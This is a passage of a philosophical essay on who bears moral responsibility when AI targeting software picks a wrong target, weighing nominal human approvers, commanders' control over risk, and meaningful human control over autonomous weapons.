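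Ignorance of the error rate is a good excuse against the aggregate argument. An approver whose superiors say the software is almost never wrong has no reason to expect a hundred mistaken deaths, and may never hear about them afterwards. Royakkers and Olsthoorn think operators may end up merely monitoring a system that in effect makes the decisions, and that we could not then reasonably hold them responsible. But they also report the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus's reply that such an operator still has to take adequate steps to learn the morally relevant facts and can be negligent for relying on the system. This reply is convincing if there is someone to ask. If the error rate is secret or unmeasured, asking will not reveal it. Still, an approver who asks and gets no answer has learned that nobody will vouch for the software, and can less easily plead ignorance after that.

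The hardest case is the analyst whose refusal would only bring in a colleague more willing to approve strikes. Christo would die anyway, and a thousand approvals would still include about a hundred mistakes. If the analyst can spot one in ten of the wrong targets and the colleague would spot none, staying saves ten people per thousand strikes. It seems odd to blame the analyst for the other 90 deaths when leaving would have meant 100.

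"Someone else would have done it" is usually a poor excuse. A hired killer can't escape blame by showing that the client had someone else lined up. Kutz's account explains this well, because it places the fault in taking part, whether or not the person made a difference. What a replacement would do therefore matters more to whether an approver should stay in the job than to whether they are to blame for approving a strike they have good reason to refuse. An analyst who stays to catch mistakes, and does catch them, can defend staying, but one who confirms everything can't use that defence because they are no better than a replacement.

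### The commander's control over the risk

Himmelreich's main aim is to show that commanders can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do. He offers a test that is sufficient for control. A person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order they can give such that:

1. If they gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

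Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander fails the test for this particular bombing, because in similar situations the drone might have attacked somebody else or nobody. But the commander passes it for the broader outcome that the drone is deployed and may bomb some target, because without the order the drone would have put nobody at risk. Himmelreich concludes that the commander controlled the risk of harm, though not which harm occurred.

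He sets out the underlying problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. The commander did not control the particular bombing.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the particular bombing.

Tracing theorists reject the second claim because they think control over an earlier choice is enough. Himmelreich rejects the third. In his view, the commander is responsible for taking a risk, which is usually what we mean when we call the commander responsible for the bombing. He also thinks commanders can foresee such risks, because neither humans nor machines always distinguish legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, and because militaries test weapons and tell commanders how likely the weapons are to malfunction.

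This answers part of Sparrow's argument. Sparrow held that blaming the officer would mean blaming them for a decision they did not control, but Himmelreich identifies one they did control. However, Himmelreich often uses "responsible" to mean only that a person has to answer for what happened. He describes a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The commander has to explain the decision, and may owe an apology, but is blameworthy only if the decision was negligent or reckless.

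Likewise, if a military commander took a reasonable risk, the surrendering soldiers would still have died wrongfully, and there might still be nobody to blame. If Sparrow is right that we owe our enemies someone who will answer for the decision to kill them, Himmelreich has found that person. But he has shown only that lacking control over the particular strike doesn't rule out blaming the commander, which isn't enough if we owe our enemies someone who deserves blame.

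In his test, Himmelreich assumes that no two people at the same level control the same outcome, which sets aside the case of the willing replacement. Without that assumption, a nominal approver fails the test if a colleague would have confirmed the score, since the strike would have happened anyway. But suppose a commander sets the threshold at 7 and approvers confirm nearly everyone who reaches it. If the threshold had been 9, Christo would not have been on the list. The commander passes the test for the outcome that people with a 7 are at risk of attack, and so controls far more than any single approver.

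### The weapon as a tool, and the captain asleep

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also holds commanders responsible, but he starts from what they authorise. On the definition he adopts, an autonomous weapon is one to which people have delegated a task. Whoever delegated the task remains responsible, because the weapon, however sophisticated, is a tool with no moral understanding.

Schieman's example is Captor, an American undersea mine from the late 1970s that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. The US Navy claimed that Captor could tell these submarines from other ships. Schieman assumes that it sometimes could not, since every system has an error rate. He argues that the Navy was therefore responsible for deciding where and when to lay the mines, to keep the risk to civilian shipping in proportion to the military objective. Commanders could manage more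 advanced weapons similarly, by restricting the area, the time and the kind of target.

He also compares such weapons with a human who could not kill discriminately. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, joined others from his platoon in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi, and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Before the murders, Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that Green's superiors were to blame for leaving him in a position to do this, and that their blame does not reduce his. He argues that their blame does not depend on Green's either, because they would have been negligent even if he had killed nobody.

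The case is good evidence that someone can be to blame for putting a dangerous agent in the field without controlling what it does next. But Green's superiors had plenty of warning, and it is much harder to blame a commander whose weapon passed every reasonable test and then failed in a way nobody expected. Schieman replies to Sparrow's worry about unfairness with "so much the worse for fairness", since command has always been a heavy burden. That may be a good reason to make commanders liable, as the law does in some cases when their subordinates commit crimes, but it is a weak reason to think they deserve blame, because if blaming someone really is unfair, they presumably don't deserve it.

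Filler makes a similar argument about ship captains. The US Navy removes a captain from command if the ship is in a negligent collision while the captain is asleep. Filler argues that commanders have to build crews that can act responsibly without constant supervision, so the captain's failure came before the collision. Likewise, as people become less able to react during a strike, responsibility shifts to those who write the rules of engagement, set the limits and authorise the system. Filler adds that commanders don't avoid responsibility by refusing to use AI, since they may then be accepting civilian deaths that a more precise, though less proven, system would have prevented.

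The firebombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War suggests how blame might be divided between commanders and approvers. Schieman observes that people seem to consider General Curtis LeMay, who commanded it, far more culpable than the bombardiers who dropped the bombs, and says he has never heard anyone suggest prosecuting the bombardiers. Kutz could agree that the bombardiers deserved much less blame and still hold that they were complicit. A nominal approver would probably deserve even less blame, since a bombardier over Tokyo must have known that there were civilians below.

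### Who pressed the start button?

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) tries to close the responsibility gap with a thought experiment about a fully automated car factory, where a person has to press a start button to begin each production cycle. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a replacement from other parts, producing a car that differs from the design. Calderonio argues that the robots have not decided anything, because they are still executing a programme that a human set in motion and would have done nothing if nobody had pressed the button.

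He uses this against Sparrow's comparison between programmers and the parents of grown children. Children eventually act without their parents, but an AI system always needs someone to activate it, however surprising its behaviour becomes. Calderonio concludes that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon satisfies the control condition, because they could have chosen not to. The commander can also foresee that the weapon might make mistakes, so we can blame them if it kills the wrong person.

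The argument shows that a human choice lies behind the killing, but Sparrow never denied that the officer chose to deploy the weapon. He objected that this choice did not determine whom the weapon would attack. Calderonio himself admits that it may be too much to hold the person at the factory fully responsible for the improvised car, since they could neither foresee nor control what the robots did. The commander's blame must therefore depend on how foreseeable the mistake was, and pressing the button does not show that the commander could have foreseen it.

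Calderonio's argument has a further problem when a person has to approve each strike. Calderonio locates control in the act of pressing the button because that act contains the last relevant human will that contributed to the harm. In Christo's case, people had activated the software that produced his score long before the analyst saw anything. The last human decision before the weapon fired will usually belong to someone near the end of the chain who was in a poor position to judge, so the argument could justify turning that person into a moral crumple zone. To avoid this, Calderonio would have to explain why an earlier decision, such as setting the threshold, matters more than a later one, and the argument could then no longer rest on which decision came last.

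### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, grant that neither the programmers nor the machine can fairly bear the blame. They propose that a president or general agree, as a condition of holding office, to be responsible for whatever autonomous weapons do in war, accepting both blame and praise. They call this "blank check" responsibility because the person agrees to it without knowing how much they will have to answer for.

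The officer needs no causal link to the killing beyond this agreement. Champagne and Tonkens compare the officer's connection to the killing with the one between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists because people agreed on it. They require the agreement to be free and informed. If someone forces an officer to sign, the officer is not liable, and the person who forced them arguably is. If nobody is willing to sign, the military should not use the weapons. They expect the prospect of punishment to make whoever signs careful about deploying the weapons.

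An obvious objection is that volunteering for blame does not make a person blameworthy. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence has not committed his crime, and a court that accepted her offer would be punishing an innocent person. Champagne and Tonkens anticipate a similar objection and reply that it assumes a responsible person must have authored the act, or have some other link to it that does not depend on agreement. They suggest that it might be wise to drop this assumption for automated warfare. But they don't explain why signing an agreement to accept blame for a killing would make someone deserve that blame.

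The signature would still be useful because it would oblige the officer to explain what happened and make amends, and would make it hard for them to claim later that they did not know the weapon was unpredictable. An officer who deployed the weapon carelessly would deserve blame for doing so, whether or not they had signed.

Champagne and Tonkens present their arrangement as a fair exchange in which a person gives up some freedom for the prestige of high office. The analyst on the night shift gets no such prestige, so the approver's confirmation should not be treated as a small blank check. For frontline soldiers, Champagne and Tonkens suggest a formal record of whether they are willing to use the weapons and accept partial responsibility. Christo's analyst could have used such a record to state that they could not check the translation, and their superiors would have had to decide what to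 do about it. The record would be much less useful if analysts had to say they were willing in order to keep their jobs.

### Sharing the blame

We could hold the group responsible instead of looking for one responsible person. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that a mistaken attack is likely to result from a series of linked errors, some human and some technical, so accountability has to cover the whole system of people and machines. In Miller's example, a soldier on the ground reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew confirms it from close-up video, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. They share the aim of killing the man if and only if they know that he is burying a bomb, and none of them can achieve it alone. Miller concludes that each of them is individually responsible for the killing,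 jointly with the others.

Miller holds that software can't share in this responsibility because it has no moral understanding and shares no aims with anyone. The people need not be equally responsible. Miller allows that the operator's moral responsibility may be diminished, and that commanders would normally deserve greater punishment than their subordinates.

Miller also considers a supervisor who could physically stop an attack but has no time to make an informed judgment about it. If using the weapon is justified at all in such a case, he holds the commanders who decided to deploy it responsible for the outcome. This supports the nominal approver's defence, although Miller is discussing weapons that attack unless someone intervenes. Lack of time matters in the same way when a strike needs approval, but refusing is easier because the strike doesn't happen if the approver does nothing.

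Sharing responsibility among many people does not necessarily leave hardly any for each of them, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide up, as the calculations with Chockler and Halpern's measure showed. In practice, though, it may still be hard to find any individual who is seriously at fault. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the ship was already not very stable. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, quotes an account of a ferry disaster in which the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. A strike like the one on Christo could go wrong in the same way. The analyst skipped some evidence, someone failed to arrange a second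 translator and someone else set the threshold a little low, and perhaps none of these failings is serious enough on its own to deserve much blame.

Miller responds that the law could hold the whole unit criminally liable, including members who failed to prevent or report what others were doing. Taylor is more sceptical in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He considers several philosophical models of collective responsibility and finds that they either do not apply to AI or do not remove the problems people associate with a responsibility gap. For example, the relatives of the dead may not be satisfied to hear that a unit is to blame if no individual in it is to blame.

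In a reply to Taylor, Wood (2024) argues that in almost all military cases at least one person is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. He has since argued, in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), that people can remain responsible for such systems if they use them as extensions of their own will. Wood is surely right that armies keep track of who ordered what, which is a useful reminder when discussions overlook the people who deploy weapons. But "everything that follows" is a much stronger claim than Himmelreich's, which covers only the risk the commander took. If Christo died because of a flaw that no reasonable test would have revealed, we would know who ordered the strike but would still have to ask whether they did anything wrong.

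### Regret without blame

Even if the analyst deserves no blame, it would be odd for them to learn that Christo was a civilian and feel only what a stranger would feel on reading about it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, because he is the one who did it. Williams called this agent-regret. Other people will rightly try to console the driver, but they would think something was wrong with him if he accepted their reassurance too easily. He may also want to do something for the family, though he knows he can't make up for the death.

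Agent-regret may explain some of the feeling that an approver must be at least partly responsible. We can think the analyst ought to care about their part in Christo's death, and even owes his family something, without thinking the analyst deserves a tenth of the blame. In one respect the analyst is more closely involved than the lorry driver, who was only trying to get somewhere. The analyst recommended killing the man on the screen and was wrong about who he was.

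The analyst's duties might include admitting their part, telling investigators exactly what they saw and skipped, and apologising if the family would want that. The state would have to pay any compensation, since it ordered the operation and can afford to. The analyst can't fulfil these duties without learning of the mistake. If the military never investigates the strike, or keeps the findings from the people who approved it, those people may go on believing that Christo was a soldier.

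## The case for removing the nominal approver

If commanders and the people who set thresholds can answer for a strike, a military does not need a nominal approver for someone to be responsible. Some writers go further and argue that the military should remove the approver. Commanders would still set limits in advance, but nobody would confirm individual strikes.

Proponents of removing the nominal approver give four independent reasons. Keeping the approver may be unfair to that person, may slow the kill chain and make its decisions worse, may deceive the public about who decides, and may distract attention from the people who set the rules.

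### Sparing the approver

In *Fire and Forget*, MacIntosh (2021) bases the argument from fairness on the operator's conscience. He describes an operator whose part in a killing is "defined so algorithmically that she has no real decision making power". A machine could do her job, but because she is there, she will feel guilty about the deaths even when the strikes were right, and she may suffer a moral injury. MacIntosh asks why we should not spare her conscience by taking her out of the loop. Her position is even more unfair if other people also blame her for mistakes she could not have caught, as Elish's work suggests they might.

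In another of MacIntosh's cases, several operators each launch a drone at the same target. If they could follow the drones and call them back, each might recall his own if he learned that it was about to be the one that killed. The strike would then fail, or the last operator would bear the guilt alone. MacIntosh thinks it may be better if they can't find out whose drone will kill, just as the members of a firing squad don't know who fired the fatal shot.

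He assumes in both cases that the killing is morally required. With Christo, that was in doubt, and the prospect of guilt might have made the analyst look harder at the evidence if there had been time. A military could also reduce the unfairness without removing anyone, by recording who set the three-minute limit and announcing that it will not punish approvers for mistakes they had no chance to catch. This would protect approvers from blame but do less to relieve their guilt.

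The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Many moral choices are tragic because no option satisfies every competing consideration. People can pretend that such a choice wasn't tragic, make it themselves and bear the psychological burden, or hand it to somebody else. All of these have drawbacks, and handing the choice to another person may only move the burden. Delegating to a machine has smaller drawbacks, but we get this benefit only if we accept that nobody may be responsible for what the machine does.

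A commander who must either bomb a rocket crew sheltering among families or let it fire on a town faces a tragic choice in this sense, but the analyst looking at Christo's score did not. If Christo was a civilian, the right answer was to leave him alone, and the analyst had no way of knowing that. Danaher's argument gives us no reason to welcome a responsibility gap in that case. Even in the commander's case, someone has to set how many of those families the machine may kill to stop the rockets, and that person has already made much of the tragic choice.

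### The conveyor belt

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, worry less about the approver than about the quality of the decision. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they dispute the assumption that people and AI working together will outperform either alone, and they expect it to fail in high-intensity warfare.

Sensors, autonomous systems and networked operations first increase the number, complexity and urgency of decisions. A bottleneck then forms, because people can't work at machine speed and can't slow events down. Each late decision also makes the next one more out of date. Finally, people improvise. The paper's title refers to an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates from a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates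 and orders the belt to go faster.

Approvers could ask for help, but their colleagues will be just as busy, and giving up goes against military culture. Hill and Gerras therefore expect them to start bundling, or approving many of the software's recommendations with one decision. The approver is then officially still "in the loop" but in practice supervises the system, a role known as being "on the loop". Approvers may also accept recommendations without the checks that procedure requires, or change the system's settings without permission so that it shows them less information or handles more decisions by itself. That would clear the queue but might hide problems that grow into a much larger failure. Hill and Gerras conclude that such improvisations "at best maintain an illusion of human control".

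This forecast rests mostly on psychology and analogy. It is most plausible in cases like a mass drone attack, where the enemy sets the pace. In a planned bombing campaign, the attacker has much more control over how fast targets come up for approval, so the bottleneck is partly the attacker's choice.

Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI built to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI built only for decision support. But that compares two different AIs, and a military could give the more sensitive one to the approver. Their suspicion has better support in research they cite by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when they believed an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected the applicants. If approvers see targets the same way, keeping a person in the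 chain may add less compassion than we hope.

MacIntosh gives several other reasons to launch a weapon and not reconsider. A commander may think most clearly before the battle, and reconsidering later would expose the decision to confusion or temptation. A threat may work only if the enemy believes that nobody will have second thoughts. If an operator can recall a weapon by radio, an enemy might be able to hack the weapon through the same link. And sometimes there is little left to judge, as with a system he imagines that defends an aircraft carrier by shooting down whatever approaches, giving priority to large, fast objects that are very close and don't identify themselves as civilian.

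These are good reasons only if the person who launches the weapon already knows what matters. MacIntosh accepts this, and thinks a commander who discovers that many more people will die than predicted should reconsider. A proper translation of Christo's message could have been equally important news. So MacIntosh's cases support removing the approver when there is nothing more to learn, but otherwise give a military a reason to let someone learn more.

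### People as they are, machines as they might be

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues more broadly that people are the problem. He thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well and controls anger. In one study he cites, trained officers from a ship's air-defence unit judged how threatening incoming aircraft were in six 18-minute scenarios. They ignored base rates, failed to allow for unreliable sources, and remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. The experienced officers were as biased as the trainees.

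Approvers may also trust the machine too much, and warning them that it can be wrong does not prevent this. Or they may trust it too little, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring information from their combat system that it was climbing. Constant vigilance exhausts approvers, but if they relax between strikes, they make mistakes when they suddenly have to concentrate.

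Heller would rather rely on what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the fighting starts, people choose a lawful target or class of target and make sure the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. These people have biases too, but they have more time to think and are less likely to be frightened or exhausted.

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic reply that Heller compares real people with an ideal machine. Some of his evidence about what machines can recognise comes from the companies that sell them. One figure, nearly 95% for identifying weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic also object on principle to letting a machine select human targets, because it cannot understand what a violent death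 is. This objection only weakly supports keeping a nominal approver, since Christo's analyst understood death but knew almost nothing about the man on the screen.

Marta Bo makes a different objection in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, which is that militaries mostly combine people and machines. People label the data and choose the assumptions, such as that someone who often changes phone numbers may be a combatant, and the software then influences what other people decide. An accuracy rate measured on one set of data may not hold in a new war. Statistics on how often people pick the wrong target are also scarce, so it is unclear how accurate the software must be to do better.

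Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that the question is empirical. He thinks a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers. Weapons might meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, he thinks, but perhaps never in dense cities. He thinks it would be ethically problematic to reject such weapons if they caused fewer civilian deaths. On combining people and machines, Heller wants humans in the loop unless we can trust the weapons, in which case he wants humans out of it.

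This is reasonable, but it doesn't support removing the approver from a system whose error rate nobody has measured. It also doesn't help much when the software is unreliable and the approver is too rushed to catch its mistakes, because his rule would keep a person in the loop who does little good. And a military that already has nominal approvers has to compare the software plus a weak check with the same software and no check, rather than soldiers with machines.

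### A false decision-maker

Hill and Gerras quote Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in November 2023, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." Many listeners would take this to mean that a person judges whether each strike should happen. If that person only confirms what software has selected, the assurance is misleading even if someone is formally responsible.

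The argument from honesty is that a military should not keep a person in the chain to create a false impression. *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) criticises accountability frameworks that embrace "illusions of human oversight" of systems operating beyond human cognition. Hill and Gerras warn that the military may also deceive itself by insisting on a central role for people: "we may lie to ourselves about the fidelity of our understanding".

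Such deception could lead to more deaths. Voters may tolerate a faster campaign because they think someone checks each target. Commanders may accept weaker testing because an approver comes later in the chain. Without the approver, voters and commanders would have more reason to ask how often the software is wrong.

However, Fitzgerald draws a very different conclusion from the illusion than Hill and Gerras do. Hill and Gerras think that AI systems that can make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable, while Fitzgerald calls for mass action to stop these systems from spreading. Someone could be honest about the illusion and hold either view. A military could also stop misleading people without removing approvers, either by giving them enough time to judge or by publishing how long they spend on each target and how often they refuse. Removing them could create a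 new pretence, since a commander who certifies a system after a short briefing from its manufacturer may be as nominal an approver as the analyst who confirmed Christo's score.

### Setting the rules in advance

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, proposes a different place for human judgment in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers or a drone then spot one that may be carrying explosives or may be harmless. Santoro disputes the usual view that only a person on the scene can weigh how the van is moving and how close it is to known threats. If such cues are systematic enough to guide a person, he argues, a model can in principle use them too. If the person is relying on intuition under stress, he thinks we shouldn't trust that intuition with lives. And if the situation is too novel for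 a model with extensive data, he doubts that one operator under extreme pressure would do better.

Whoever decides, some threats will get through and some harmless people will die. Santoro argues that the military should set the balance between these errors in advance, through doctrine, rules of engagement and legal and political accountability. Suppose a military considers a strike on a harmless van nine times as bad as letting a dangerous one through, and a particular van has probability p of being dangerous. The expected harm is 9 × (1 − p) from striking and p from holding fire, so striking is better only if p is above 0.9. If the military considered the errors equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5. Two operators who both put the probability at 0.7 could therefore reach opposite decisions because they value the occupants' lives differently, and it is hard to see why the decision should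 depend on who is on shift.

Santoro's reply about novelty is weaker. A person who does not understand a situation may notice this and wait. They may also know something the system doesn't, for instance because a patrol has just called to say it searched the van. But Santoro mainly rejects relying on an operator who is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system.

He also keeps people at both levels. Some set the parameters beforehand, and others monitor operations and step in if the system as a whole seems to be failing, for example because its attacks drift from the expected pattern. Monitors could easily miss a moderate problem. Suppose the share of wrong targets rises from 10% to 15%. After 100 strikes, there would be about 15 mistakes instead of the expected 10, but 15 or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if nothing had changed. After 400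 strikes, the evidence would be convincing, but about 60 strikes would already have hit the wrong target. Someone would also have to investigate the strikes to identify the mistakes. A sudden jump in the number of recommended targets would be much easier to notice.

Wood explains why people who set a weapon's rules may have more control than people who approve its strikes. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. A system is "will-extending" if its users understand it well enough to predict roughly what it will do and limit it to what they intend. It is "will-offloading" if it leads them to substitute its output for their own judgment.

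Wood's example of a will-extending system is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell tanks from cars but may mistake bulldozers or farm machinery for tanks. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it near farms only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. It might still hit a bulldozer. Wood compares this to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, knowing there may be civilians inside. The soldier controls the weapon but not all of its effects.

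Decision-support software can weaken a person's control over an attack. The software gives its recommendation first, which frames the person's later thinking, and people who trust its recommendations more than their own judgment tend to defer to it. Someone who defers in this way is, in Wood's words, "not meaningfully controlling anything". A nominal approver may therefore have less control than a commander whose weapon attacks with nobody watching. Wood adds that, with good design and training, decision-support software can improve a person's judgment.

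Removing the analyst would not necessarily make the system that scored Christo an extension of the commander's will. A commander can work out what else is as heavy and loud as a tank, but it is much harder to foresee who will get a 7 from a mixture of posts, calls and movements. A commander who relies on that score without understanding it has also offloaded the judgment, and for a whole town at once. Wood assumes that users act in good faith and know their system's limits, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also says that his argument does not necessarily support using unsupervised weapons.

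Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, describes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum how militaries already rely on rules in this way. An observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for risks to civilians and friendly troops, and the gun crews carry out the request. No single person in this process considers whether the killing is moral. When innocent people die, the blame often falls on the commander who had improper procedures in place. Bogosian thinks the engineer or programmer of an autonomous weapon would be blamed in the same way. Santoro would also distinguish between an engineer who followed established protocols in good faith and one who ignored a known failure.

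### What removal could make worse

In response to Hill and Gerras, one reader asked whether AI would give officials "plausible deniability" by letting them say, "Sorry, the machine did it." An investigator can question even a badly placed approver. Without an approver, the commander can say that the threshold seemed reasonable, the engineer that the software met its specification, and the procurement officer that the tests looked satisfactory. Bo fears that accountability could become so diffuse that it effectively disappears.

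Heller replies that involving many people can make it easier to hold somebody responsible, since one guilty person is enough. If a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones, the officer who activated it may not have known it could. But a programmer who knew about the limitation could be guilty of aiding and abetting a war crime. If nobody had a guilty state of mind, Heller says, the gap in responsibility is the same one that already exists for soldiers. A soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for a tank commits no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent.

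That rule could also protect a commander who carelessly but honestly believed that a 7 was high enough. A better reply is that a blameless approver never closed the responsibility gap. Blaming them only made it look as though someone had answered for the death. If a military removes the approver and requires a named officer to sign for the threshold, the area and the expected error rate, investigators can question someone who made a real decision. The reader's worry is justified if the military removes the approver and changes nothing else.

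Another objection is that a useless check may still be no worse than having no check. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 strikes, 100 of which have the wrong target. The effect of an approver depends on how well they can tell the wrong targets from the right ones:

| What the approver does | Wrongful strikes stopped | Sound strikes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 5% of strikes at random | 5 | 45 |
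| Refuses 20% of the wrongful strikes and 2% of the sound ones | 20 | 18 |

Removing an approver who confirms everything does not by itself save anyone, because the same strikes go ahead. To argue that removal improves decisions, one has to show that the approver does some harm. The delay might make the targeting data stale, and if this adds ten wrongful strikes, the approver has to stop ten to offset them. Testing might also be weaker because the approver is there. Both effects are plausible, but Hill and Gerras, Heller and Santoro do not estimate their size. The approver in the last row, who misses four wrongful strikes in five, still prevents 20. Whether that is worth losing 18 sound strikes depends on what the targets would have gone on to do.

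Approvers can also act as witnesses. Some of the evidence that approval can be nominal comes from approvers themselves, such as the user of Israel's Lavender targeting system who reported having "zero added value as a human". A military could log the software's selection time and confidence score for each target, but it would also decide who sees the logs.

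## The case for real human control or no use at all

The strike on Christo goes ahead whether a military keeps a nominal approver or removes them. On another view, both arrangements are wrong, and a military should not use the system to make a strike that nobody can control well enough to answer for. It could still use the software for other purposes, such as choosing where to send a patrol.

People who hold this view usually ask for meaningful human control, which is control good enough that the outcome reflects human reasons and a person can answer for it. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*), and diplomats soon took it up in treaty talks. The phrase still has no generally accepted definition.

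### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an influential account of what "meaningful human control" should mean. They first explain why being in the loop is not enough. A person in the loop may lack information or options, may control one part of a system while other parts matter more morally, or may act deliberately without understanding what the system can do. All of these problems apply to Christo's analyst.

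Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then adapt Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. They extend the process that has to respond to reasons from one person's thinking to a system that also includes the software, the weapon and everyone who works with them. For people to have meaningful control, this system has to meet two conditions.

Tracking, as they call it, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to those reasons. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final, and you go to make coffee when Federer is about to win. While you are away, it starts to rain, and the BBC switches to last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. You come back, see him win and turn off the television. Play then resumes, and Federer wins. Your belief that he is the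 champion is true, and you had good reason for it, but you didn't know it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost this year's match.

A targeting system can also be right by accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. We can test the system that scored Christo by asking whether it would have spared him if he had been a civilian. As a civilian running a café near a base, he might still have had soldiers among his contacts, and his score would probably have been much the same. The analyst would not have discovered the difference in three minutes. The system therefore fails the tracking condition, even if Christo was a soldier.

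The tracking condition is harder to apply to software that is usually but not always right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that probabilistic systems can satisfy it, and say that we may need to set a reliability threshold, but they don't say what it should be. Two people could therefore accept the condition and still disagree about whether a system that picks the wrong person 10% of the time meets it.

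The tracing condition is met when we can trace the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The drunk driver made the earlier decision to drink himself, but here someone other than the system's operator may have made the earlier decision.

One of their examples is a collision-avoidance system that can make an airliner swerve. Pilots normally defer to it when they have only a split second to react. Pilots ought to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow them to do their duty, and a pilot who doesn't check and then can't prevent a crash may be responsible for it. But pilots also have to rely on engineers and inspectors. If the pilot did nothing wrong and the system was badly designed, the responsibility falls on the designers, who have a duty to build systems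 that users can check.

Christo's analyst does not satisfy the tracing condition, because they don't understand how the software arrived at a 7. But the condition requires only one person with that kind of understanding, and an officer who chose the threshold after studying the software's mistakes might qualify. A nominal approver therefore helps with neither condition. If the system meets both, it does so because of its design and other people, and it would still meet them without the approver.

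The theory is therefore more permissive than it may sound. It does not require anyone to approve each strike, and the reasons a system tracks can be those of a designer or a legislator. Other supporters of meaningful human control, such as Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

### When an AI agent interprets the battlefield

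An officer who sets limits in advance must be able to predict roughly how the system will apply them. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that AI agents undermine this form of control too. She defines an agent as a large language model that can plan, use tools such as databases and sensors, remember what it has done, and keep working until it reaches a goal.

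Davidovic, a philosopher, focuses on data fusion, the combining of drone video, radar, intercepted messages and other reports into one picture of the battlefield. Older software requires people to specify in advance what to look for, but a commander could tell an agent that a hostage seems to be in one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent might notice that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. It is unclear how far militaries have got with such uses, but the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

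An agent decides when it has enough evidence, when to send another sensor and when to ask a person. It also interprets what it finds, for example when a drone, a patrol and an intercepted message disagree about the size of a convoy. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones, reorders them as the situation changes, and uses its memory of earlier events to judge new ones. If shade from trees once made an enemy vehicle look a different colour, the agent may accept a less certain identification the next time it sees a vehicle under trees, without needing anyone's approval.

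Davidovic's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human judgment does its job in the kill chain only if it is a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome.
2. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine why a military strikes one target and not another.
3. When an agent does this work, it takes over the initiative and interpretation that people used to provide.
4. So human judgment no longer explains why the military struck one target and not another, and it no longer does its job.

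By an explanation she means something modest, namely the factors we would mention first if someone asked why things happened as they did.

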